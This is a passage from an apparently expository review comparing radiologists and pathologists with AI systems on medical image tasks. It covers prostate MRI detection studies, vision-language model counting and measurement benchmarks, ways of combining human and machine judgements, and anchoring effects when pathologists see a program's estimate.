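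In the 2024 PI-CAI study, more than 200 teams developed AI to detect prostate cancer on MRI, and the organisers combined the five best programs. They compared the combined program with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 scans, using biopsy results and an average of five years of follow-up to establish who had cancer. Radboudumc's *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists* states that the AI found nearly 7% more significant cancers. The scans came from four specialist centres in the Netherlands and Norway, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

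The successor study, SCARLET-1, appeared in the journal *Radiology* in October 2026. The researchers trained its program, PI-CAI-2B, on 18,471 scans and tested it on men from three trials that had supplied no training data. These were PRIME, which covered men with suspected cancer in 11 countries, and two screening trials, STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in and around London. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, gives the AUC for each trial, which is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen man with significant cancer above a randomly chosen man without it. Guessing would give 50%. The program reached 86% in PRIME, 89% in STHLM3-MRI and 84% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM.

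SCARLET-1 also measured how often the program agreed with the diagnosis each man had received in the trial. The program agreed 83% of the time in PRIME, compared with 67.4% for radiologists, and 87.7% of the time in IP1-PROSTAGRAM, compared with 72.8% for radiologists.

The protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons to be cautious about calling these gaps a clear win for the AI. First, the radiologists' percentages do not describe the people who read the trial scans. Saha and colleagues planned to estimate those percentages from the 62 radiologists in the PI-CAI study, who had made 6,174 readings of 400 other scans. With about 15 readings per scan, Saha and colleagues could compare more than 100 pairs of radiologists on each scan and work out how often an average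 radiologist agrees with a colleague. They then adjusted for how common cancer was in each trial.

The second reason concerns the diagnosis itself. Doctors seldom take a biopsy from a man whose scan looks clear, so about 33% of the men in PRIME, 59% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM and 67% in STHLM3-MRI had no tissue result. For most of these men, the "correct" answer was the joint opinion of at least two expert radiologists who had read the MRI. If the experts and the program both missed a cancer, the miss would count as agreement. Saha and colleagues chose agreement as their main measure because they could not calculate accuracy without leaving out many of the men. They conclude that the AI performs comparably to routine radiology readings, and do not claim that it is better.

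Performance also varied by place. At a stricter threshold, the program found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in STHLM3-MRI, but it would have caused more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it detected about as many significant cancers with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. A hospital that adopted the published threshold could not know in advance which result it would get. The Dutch trade publication ICT&health reported this variation in its headline, *AI spoort prostaatkanker op, prestaties verschillen per ziekenhuis* (2026) ("AI detects prostate cancer, performance differs by hospital").

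Other comparisons were close to even. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* pooled ten studies and found the AI's sensitivity comparable to or slightly better than the radiologists', with similar specificity. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), which used scans from several British hospitals, the radiologists did better, with 99% sensitivity and 73% specificity against 95% and 67% for a commercial program. The radiologists' results came from the original hospital readings, made with support from a team of other specialists. The radiologists in PI-CAI had no such support, so part of the AI's lead in that study may have come from testing people under worse conditions than they normally work in.

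Radiologists and a program can have similar overall accuracy but make different errors. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared a licensed program with routine readings in 959 men who all had biopsies, of whom 830 had significant cancer. The AUCs were 0.763 and 0.739, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study's sensitivities and specificities imply that the radiologists missed 33 cancers and the program missed 72. Among the 129 men without significant cancer, the program mistook mimics for cancer less often, calling 81 scans suspicious where the radiologists called 102.

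A familiar disease can also be harder to recognise in an unfamiliar group of patients. Some men with low-risk prostate cancer choose active surveillance, which means regular checks instead of treatment. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of 600 patients in which an AI program had an overall AUC of 81.3% but did significantly worse in men under surveillance. SCARLET-1 would not have revealed such a weakness, because its test groups excluded men with any earlier finding of prostate cancer. It also excluded scans that showed only part of the gland or lacked a required image type.

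All of these studies used existing scans. PARADIGM, a trial led by University College London that began in 2026, will test whether AI can match expert radiologists on new patients, according to MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026).

The evidence already shows that AI can recognise disease. For a man with suspected prostate cancer, no previous diagnosis and a usable scan, current AI is about as good as an average specialist. But PI-CAI-2B scores only the likelihood of significant prostate cancer, so it would not flag a bladder tumour on the same scan. Radiologists can notice findings they aren't looking for, as four did with the gorilla, even though others missed it. A classifier has no output for reporting such a finding.

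### Right answers from wrong counts

Vision-language models do not have this restriction, because a user can ask them about anything in the image. However, they count badly, which seems odd for a computer.

*See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PathoVernier to measure this. It has 759 questions about 553 small images of stained tissue. Earlier researchers had marked and labelled the nuclei in these images, so a program could calculate the correct counts. Pathology experts then checked each question against its image. Some questions ask which region has the highest density of a type of cell, or whether one region has more of them than another. Others ask the model to compare two cell types, or to find the densest region and then the proportion of a certain cell type within it. The model has to report its counts along with its answer.

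A count is acceptable if it is within 10% of the reference, or within one cell for small numbers. Zhang and colleagues then calculated what share of the counts behind correct answers were outside this tolerance. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Share of answers correct | Share of counts outside tolerance, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
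| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open model) | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| ASPECT-8B (Qwen3-VL-8B after special training) | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Even when GPT-5.5 answered correctly, three-quarters of its counts were wrong. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right region and the right proportion category, but reported 12 lymphocytes where there were 7. Wrong counts can still lead to a right answer because most of the questions are comparisons. If one region has 60 tumour cells and another has 30, a model that reports 40 and 25 will still choose the region with more. The same errors would matter if a laboratory needed to know whether a sample contained at least 100 tumour cells.

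These figures are close to what a person might achieve at a glance. If estimates have no bias and a spread of 20% of the true number, as in the dot experiments, 38% will be within 10% of the truth. Gemini's counts were within tolerance about 30% of the time across all questions. The comparison is rough, because people are exact for very small numbers and the dots were easier to identify than cells. But it suggests that a vision-language model's count is about as trustworthy as a quick human estimate, and far less trustworthy than a careful human count.

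Adapting models to medicine or pathology did not solve the problem. Four such models scored between 0.12 and 0.30 on PathoVernier, all below the general Qwen3-VL-8B. Yet two of them, PathGen-LLaVA and Patho-R1, beat Qwen3-VL-8B on a separate test of classifying tissue. These models, like people, can be good at naming what is in an image without being good at estimating how much of it there is.

ASPECT-8B did better because Zhang and colleagues trained it on counts directly. It had to predict the number of cells of each type as well as the answer, and a later stage rewarded answers that were correct and followed from its own counts. When they left out the training on counts, the first-stage model answered slightly more questions correctly (0.72 instead of 0.70), but its share of accurate counts fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Judged on answers alone, that version would have seemed better. ASPECT-8B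 also had an advantage over the other models because most of its training images came from the same five collections as the test images, although no image appeared in both sets.

Vision-language models also miscount simple shapes. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on plain drawings of up to 20 triangles, squares or circles with no overlaps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the exact number for 58% of images with one kind of shape and 30% of images with three kinds. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 44% to 23%. People also make more mistakes when they have to count one colour among others, but a person who takes the time to point at each shape will get nearly every count right. The models behaved as if they were estimating. Their counts were usually close, and Gemini's were off by only 4% on average with one kind of shape.

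### When the arithmetic is right and the measurement is wrong

Measuring a length or an angle poses a similar problem. *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 public sets of scans, X-rays and ultrasound images in which people had already outlined organs and lesions or marked landmarks. It tests open models on finding structures, estimating tumour size, and measuring distances and angles. The prompt gave the physical size of a pixel and explained the method, which was to estimate the coordinates of the relevant points and calculate the measurement from them.

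Existing models did poorly, so Yao and colleagues trained their own, MedVision-V0, on 121,000 examples. It did much better, and because it outputs its coordinates, they could separate two sources of error. Position error is the distance between the model's points and the true ones, as a percentage of the image's diagonal. Arithmetic error is the difference between the model's result and the correct result for its coordinates. In a second version, the model passed the calculation to a computer program.

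| Task | Position error | Arithmetic error | Final error | Final error with calculation by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Angle | 1.6% | 25.9% | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Tumour or lesion size | 6.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 26.3% |

The program reduced the arithmetic error to zero, but the final errors hardly changed because the model was calculating correctly from points in the wrong place. On the 512-pixel square images used in training, a position error of 6% is about 43 pixels, compared with about 12 pixels for the landmarks used to measure an angle. Lesions are harder to locate because their shape and position vary, whereas a landmark such as the tip of the chin is in roughly the same place in everyone. Size errors may understate the problem, since a model can measure the wrong tissue and still report a plausible length.

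A small error in a landmark's position can cause a large error in an angle. If two landmarks are 50 pixels apart and the model places one of them 10 pixels to the side of its true position, the line between them turns by 11 degrees. That is a serious error in an angle of 30 degrees, and a calculator can't correct it because it would use the misplaced landmark's coordinates.

As with measuring software, the hard part is finding the right objects. Yao and colleagues gave the model a calculator, which helped with the arithmetic, the easy part. A model that called measuring software could in principle do much better, because the software would find the nuclei or outline the lesion. The count would include the software's errors, but the user could check the software's marks. The model would still have to choose the right program, region and settings. MedVision and PathoVernier do not test that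 arrangement.

### Five fingers by default

A model's answer may also reflect what is usually there instead of what the image shows. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 vision-language models on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of normal anatomy. The unusual images included hands with extra fingers, hearts on the right side of the chest and kidneys fused into one. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers or kidneys the image showed.

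The models' average accuracy was 71% on normal anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. GPT-5, the best of them on the unusual images, scored 80% and 44%, and three medical students who answered the same questions scored 91% and 83%. Most of the models' errors were answers that would have been correct for normal anatomy. When a hand had more than five fingers, they answered "five" 74% of the time, and when the kidneys had fused, they answered "two" 96% of the time.

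Ordinary tests would hardly detect this problem. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at the lower end. A model that answered "two kidneys" without using the image would be right for the other 499. But a surgeon most needs the correct answer for the patient with the horseshoe kidney.

Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. Within one family of models, increasing the size about a hundredfold raised accuracy on unusual anatomy from 25.0% to 25.9%. Longer reasoning changed the results by 1 to 4 percentage points. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual improved results for most of them by 4 to 14 points, but a wide gap remained. The models could answer "unsure" but almost never did. Asking two of them to draw a box around each organ or finger before counting did not close the gap either, though the researchers note that this result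 is not evidence about software built for detection.

People have expectations too. The pathologists relied on context when they graded the same nuclei more severely against a high-grade background, and so did the radiologists who looked at a gorilla and didn't report it. But the students, who had the same question and image as the models, understood what the question was about and usually found the extra fingers once they looked for them.

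A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a common emergency that can kill within hours if untreated. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested small open models on 432 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of them. They described the signs of a collapsed lung in fluent medical language, then stated without hedging that the signs were absent. MedGemma detected 38% of the cases and Lingshu detected 67%.

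Kale and Bajwa ruled out the obvious explanations. The two models also detected none of the 432 cases in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, including the 144 largest. Full-resolution images did not help, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected only 4%. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell which X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so that activity contained some of the evidence missing from their answers. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision started from the same base model, so the difference between 0% and 67% came from how their developers had trained them further.

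The wording of a diagnosis can affect whether a model recognises it. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that match tissue images to written diagnoses. Replacing a diagnosis with an equivalent phrase changed the results markedly. A pathologist would treat "invasive" and "infiltrating" ductal carcinoma as the same disease.

### Which differences are likely to last

Some of the difference between people and machines comes from human vision and will not change with newer models. People will still misjudge large numbers of objects at a glance, and a demanding count will still make them miss other things because their attention is limited.

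The word "machine", by contrast, covers systems with little in common. Measuring software is designed to count objects correctly, but vision-language models are not, and those of 2025 and early 2026 usually got their counts wrong. That could change quickly, because extra training raised one small model's score on PathoVernier from 0.37 to 0.75, and companies have released newer general models since Zhang and colleagues ran their tests. A hospital would need to test the particular version it planned to use, and to check its counts as well as its answers.

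Whether people are better than machines at recognition now also depends on the question and on when the comparison was made. Radiologists no longer have a clear advantage over AI in detecting significant prostate cancer in the kinds of patient on which developers have trained and tested it. They still have one where examples are scarce or where nobody has built the AI to look for the finding, such as an unexpected tumour at the edge of the scan. A classifier with a single output has that limit by design, and more training on the same question will not remove it. For general models, the limit may be temporary. The medical students had a very large lead over them on unusual anatomy, but the models tested were from 2025.

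## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than improving the person's performance. Suppose a pathologist is right 80% of the time, a program 90%, and the pathologist with the program's help 85%. The program has helped the pathologist, but it would have made fewer errors on its own.

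A person and a machine with different strengths can do better together than either alone, but they don't always. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but they are both wrong on only 5. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore make only 5 errors. Otherwise, someone has to choose between them in the 18 cases where only one is right. Tossing a coin would get about 9 of these wrong, making about 14 errors in total, one more than the AI makes alone. To do better than the AI alone, the choice has to be right in at least 11 of the 18 cases.

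A hospital can combine the work of a clinician and a machine by averaging their estimates, by assigning each case to one of them, or by splitting the steps of each case between them.

### Averaging two estimates

If a clinician estimates 30% tumour cells and a program reports 20%, the average is 25%. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. How much it helps depends on the spread of each side's errors and on how strongly those errors are correlated. If neither side is biased,

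combined spread² = w²M² + (1 − w)²C² + 2w(1 − w)rMC,

where M is the machine's spread, C is the clinician's, r is the correlation between their errors and w is the weight on the machine's estimate. The combined spread is smallest when

w = (C² − rMC) / (C² + M² − 2rMC).

Economists combine forecasts in the same way, and The Economics Network sets out the derivation for students.

Suppose the clinician's errors have a spread of 10 percentage points and the machine's errors have a spread of 6. The table shows the result for three levels of correlation.

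| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the machine | Spread with best weight | Spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 6.0 | 7.2 |

When the clinician's and the machine's errors are independent, the best weighting of their estimates reduces the spread from the machine's 6 points to 5.1. The gain disappears once the correlation between their errors reaches the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, here 6 points to 10, or 0.6. At that correlation, the clinician's errors behave like the machine's errors plus an independent error of 8 points (6² + 8² = 10²), so the clinician's estimate adds only noise and the best weighting ignores it. Equal weighting stops helping at a correlation of about 0.07, and at 0.6 it does worse than the machine alone.

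Above the ratio, the formula gives the clinician a negative weight, which moves the result away from the clinician's estimate. This could reduce the error in principle. But Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang found that negative weights in forecasting have large variances when estimated from data, and forecasters usually set them to zero.

Clinicians and programs can make the same errors for several reasons. If both score the same hot spot, they share its sampling error. If a program learned from cells that pathologists had labelled, it may have learned their mistakes too. Having the clinician and the program assess different fields would remove some of the shared error.

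Averaging does not remove bias either. In the Monza study, the tumour percentages in patients' reports were 25 points too high on average. If the clinician in the example had that bias, giving the clinician's estimate 26% of the weight would raise the combined estimate by 6.6 points. The typical error would rise to √(5.1² + 6.6²), or about 8 points, compared with 6 for the machine alone.

To find the best weight for each estimate when combining a person's with a machine's, a hospital needs a set of cases with a good reference standard. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) discusses the long-standing puzzle in economics that a simple average often beats weights estimated from past data. But a simple average is a poor choice when one estimate is much more precise than the other, as a careful machine count may be compared with a person's estimate at a glance.

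Often nobody knows how accurate a new AI system is on the task at hand. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can still be sure of gaining from such a system. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relationship with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, to guarantee a gain. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors when they compared forecasts by people and by language models. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

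*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the AI is good enough to help but not so good that the person should leave the task to it. This range narrows as the two rely on more of the same information.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that included both clinicians and AI models diagnosed cases more accurately than clinicians or AI alone, because clinicians and AI made systematically different errors. The result may not carry over to images, where the same blur or bad staining could mislead both.

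### Allocating cases

If a person and a machine disagree about whether a patient has cancer, averaging their diagnoses isn't useful, so someone has to choose between them. Case allocation makes this choice by assigning each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a proof that rules based only on overall accuracy generally cannot make a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows that the gap in performance between the person and the machine also has to vary enough from one type of case to another, although both may find the same type harder.

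Suppose half of all cases are typical and half are unusual. A program is right on 95% of typical cases and 65% of unusual ones, for an average of 80%. A clinician is right on 85% of typical cases and 80% of unusual ones, for an average of 82.5%. Sending every typical case to the program and every unusual one to the clinician would raise accuracy to 87.5%. But someone has to tell the two types apart before anyone knows the diagnosis. If 40% of each type were missorted, accuracy would fall to 82.5%, the same as if the clinician had read every case.

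Assigning each case to either the person or the machine can help even when averaging their answers does not. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which a person and a machine each learned to make predictions from partly different information. As their information overlapped more, combining their answers within a case helped less, while choosing between them case by case helped more.

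In learned deferral, a program learns from past cases when to give its own answer and when to pass the case to a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) introduced CoDoC, an early system of this kind for medical imaging. CoDoC works with an existing image classifier without altering it, and its only input for a new case is the classifier's confidence score.

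CoDoC learns from past cases, each with the classifier's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the classifier and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they are right more often. Deferring a case because the classifier has low confidence therefore does not always help, since clinicians may find it just as hard. The training cases from British breast screening included only 243 cancers, too few to estimate accuracy separately at every score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many different cutoffs would fit the past cases equally well, and some would do badly on new ones.

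Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women. In the British system, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. This process found 67.6% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96.1%. The classifier alone was worse on both measures (64.9% and 93.9%). When CoDoC chose between the classifier's decision and the readers' for each case, it did better than either, with a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%. Each woman's mammogram also needed 1.4 fewer human readings on average. The test used old records, so deferring a case meant looking up what the readers had already decided.

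The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues paired CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays. For three of them, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without losing sensitivity. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. The clinicians and these two programs may still have made different errors, but the score could not be used to identify which cases to defer.

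Later work adds a third option, sending the case to a clinician along with the AI's opinion. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9% and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral matched the AI alone at 92.0%. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system sent 38% of cases to a radiologist.

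The best version did equally well when it was given only the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and not the X-ray. It had apparently learned which source was more reliable for each finding, a rule simple enough for a hospital to write on a sheet of paper. But the dataset was small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' opinions into one imaginary reader because different radiologists had read different X-rays. The gain might be smaller with a real radiologist, whose strengths differ from the group's.

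One way to divide the work is to ask a vision-language model how confident it is and defer to a person when its confidence is low. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight open models, which had to say whether single slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence cutoff kept errors to 5% or less of the remaining answers for any model, even though the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the correct answers. With 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24% of the slices and the other models at most 2.5%.

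Gemma-4-12B's stated confidence averaged 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it wrongly reported one. This confidence mostly reflected which answer the model had given.

Testing a model only on healthy people can hide how often it misses abnormalities. InternVL2.5-8B wrongly reported an abnormality on only 4% of slices from healthy volunteers, so it would meet a 5% error limit on those slices without deferring any. But it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients. Some of those showed changes caused by treatment, which a model might reasonably not label as a tumour. Even so, a cutoff checked only on healthy brains would have looked safe.

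Researchers have also extended deferral from whole cases to parts of an image. In *DeferredSeg* (2026), a program that outlines structures in medical images can defer individual pixels to human experts, for example where a border is unclear.

### Splitting the steps of one case

Averaging and case allocation both have the clinician and the machine do the same job. A task split gives each the steps they do better. For a Ki-67 index or a tumour cell percentage, the pathologist could identify the tumour and the program could count the nuclei.

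Suppose that identifying the right cells adds an error with a spread of 3 points when a pathologist does it and 8 when a program does. Counting adds 9 points when the pathologist estimates by eye and 1 when the program counts. If the errors are unbiased and independent, they combine as follows:

| Method | Spread of the final number |
|---|---|
| Pathologist does both steps | √(3² + 9²) = 9.5 |
| Program does both steps | √(8² + 1²) = 8.1 |
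| Best average of those two results | 6.1 |
| Pathologist identifies, program counts | √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 |

The figures are invented but follow the pattern of strengths Bankhead describes. Splitting the task leaves out the pathologist's poor count and the program's poor identification, whereas averaging only reduces their effect.

When the task is split, each side's errors pass into the final number, with no second estimate to offset them. If the pathologist includes an area of carcinoma in situ, the program will report the wrong index even though it counts the nuclei there accurately.

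Both kinds of error affect the weighted Ki-67 score. In the earlier example, 5% of nuclei were positive in 60% of the tumour and 30% were positive in the other 40%, for a score of 15%. If a program counts the nuclei perfectly but the pathologist judges the two areas to be equal in size, the score becomes 17.5%. If the pathologist judges the sizes correctly but the program reports 24% instead of 30% for the smaller area, the score is 12.6%. A better program can correct only the second error.

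Splitting a task therefore works best when the person's step is one that people do well. If a pathologist estimates what share of a tumour stains strongly, the calculation again depends on a visual estimate of quantity. Marking out the invasive tumour is better suited to a person, since Hamilton and colleagues found that two pathologists agreed fairly well when they did this in lung cancer.

### Evidence from experiments

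Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

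Whether combining a person with an AI helped depended strongly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

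Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so someone who was bad at spotting the AI's errors could easily overrule its correct answers.

Whether a clinician improves on a program's results depends partly on how accurate the program already is. Suppose the clinician corrects half of the program's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers. If the program is right in 80 cases out of 100, the clinician corrects 10 errors and introduces about 2, a net gain of about 8 correct answers. If it is right in 98, the clinician corrects 1 error and introduces about 3, a net loss of about 2. The clinician behaves the same way in both cases, but the more accurate program leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct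 answers to override.

People may also correct the AI less when it is much stronger than they are. Campagner and colleagues found this in an analysis of seven clinical case studies and call it the "dominance trap". Separate experiments examine how clinicians respond to a machine's number.

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and many of the participants were not experts. The average is therefore better evidence about joint decisions than about joint measurements, and may not apply to specialists. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor predictor of how any one system will perform.

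Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors in the data may remain.

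A person and a machine can still do better together than either alone, even though the average effect is negative. Hemmer and colleagues trace this gain to differences in the information each side has and in what each can do with it. They tested the effect of different information by asking people to estimate house prices with help from an AI that had no photographs. The AI's average error was $163,080. When people had no photographs either, the joint estimates were off by $160,095, which was not a significant improvement. When people could see a photograph of each house, the joint error fell to $148,009, although people's unaided estimates were still much worse than the AI's. A clinician who knows the patient's history has a similar advantage over a program that sees only the scan.

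Researchers had 144 people classify 15 distorted photographs with help from one of two AI models. People alone got about 30% wrong, and each model alone got 27% wrong. People helped by an ordinary model got 25% wrong, while those helped by a model trained to do well on images that people find hard got 15% wrong. The researchers had picked the photographs from a larger test set so that the two models were equally accurate on them. Across the whole test set, the second model was less accurate, with 34% errors against 27% for the ordinary one. A hospital choosing between two such models on accuracy alone would buy the one that improves people's results less.

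Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, compared a radiologist supported by AI with an AI supported by a radiologist. The task was to predict from an MRI scan whether a brain tumour would show up brightly after an injection of contrast dye. Doctors would like to know this because some patients should avoid the dye. Eleven radiologists each assessed 100 cases. The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

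| Who made the final decision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist who saw the AI's prediction | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI that used the radiologist's answer | 0.841 |

The AI helped the radiologists, but they still performed well below the AI alone. Some of their improvement may have come from seeing the scans twice, because they always assessed the scans first without the AI and then with it later the same week.

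Only the AI that used the radiologist's answer did better than either the radiologist or the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, a formula added the radiologist's answer and stated confidence to the AI's prediction, with a weight that Ruffle and colleagues had tuned on other cases. The AI's specificity rose from 0.727 to 0.779, while its sensitivity fell from 0.920 to 0.910. The method combines averaging with case allocation, and it prevents the radiologist from overriding the AI when the AI is confident. However, the overall gain was under two points and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the gain could be due to chance.

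Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate steps to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, a range that includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour showed better results than the others, relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, because those studies may have differed from the others in other ways too, and they ask for controlled experiments to test it.

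## What clinicians do when shown the machine's number

A pathologist who sees a program's estimate of 34% tumour cells can accept it, ignore it or choose a figure in between. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This is called anchoring. The program's estimate is relevant, so moving towards it is often wise. Deferring to the program becomes automation bias when a clinician gives up a correct judgement for the program's wrong one, or misses something because the program did not flag it.

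### Closer agreement, sometimes on the wrong number

During an online seminar in April 2022, 69 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in ten images of bowel cancer, each a quarter of a millimetre across. They then saw the images again with a program's percentage and a coloured dot on every cell, red for tumour and yellow for the rest, and gave a second estimate. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, compared both estimates with a hand count.

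With the program's help, the pathologists' average distance from the hand count fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. (The paper calls this figure a standard deviation, but it must be an average distance, because for some images it is smaller than the spread around the pathologists' own average, which is impossible for a standard deviation.) The gap between the highest and lowest estimates for an image shrank from 52 points to 28, and the ICC rose from 0.80 to 0.93. The pathologists changed 477 of their 690 estimates, and 71% of the changes brought them closer to the hand count.

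The rise in the ICC is weaker evidence than the fall in error, because pathologists who all follow the same program will agree even when it is wrong. Two of the images show this:

| | Image 2 | Image 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand count | 49% | 73% |
| Program | 39% | 65% |
| Average estimate without the program | 41.3% | 75.8% |
| Average estimate with the program | 40.2% | 69.1% |
| Range without the program | 20–75% | 50–90% |
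| Range with the program | 20–50% | 50–85% |

In both images the program had missed part of the tumour, and the pathologists' average moved towards its figure and away from the hand count. For image 9 the average started slightly too high and ended too low, which a more careful second look would not explain. Even here the typical pathologist got closer to the hand count, because the most extreme estimates moved towards the middle.

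The program's errors also consistently lowered its percentage of tumour cells. It tended to split long, thin supporting cells in two, which inflated the number of non-tumour cells, and its percentage was not above the hand count in any of the ten images. An error like that influences everyone who sees the number, so a second pathologist who has also seen it will not reveal the error.

Frei and colleagues conclude that pathologists using the program did better than either the pathologists or the program alone. Their figures support this for only four of the ten images. Across all ten, the program alone differed from the hand count by an average of 4.1 points, and the pathologists using it differed by 5.8. Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled results from many experiments, also found that people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two.

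The pathologists were poor judges of how much the program had influenced them. They rated its help as not useful for 32 estimates, yet changed 23 of those. They also said they were more confident in 80% of their second estimates. Because both rounds took place in one session, some may have remembered their first answers and stayed near them, so the program's influence could be stronger in practice.

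### Better on average and no better at the threshold

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a less reliable program. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's help. The images came from three public collections of breast and bowel cancer, including the Swiss one, but the AI had been trained on only one of the three. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged ten of the images under a ten-second countdown.

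The AI improved the experts' accuracy. The table gives their average distance from the true value, in percentage points:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

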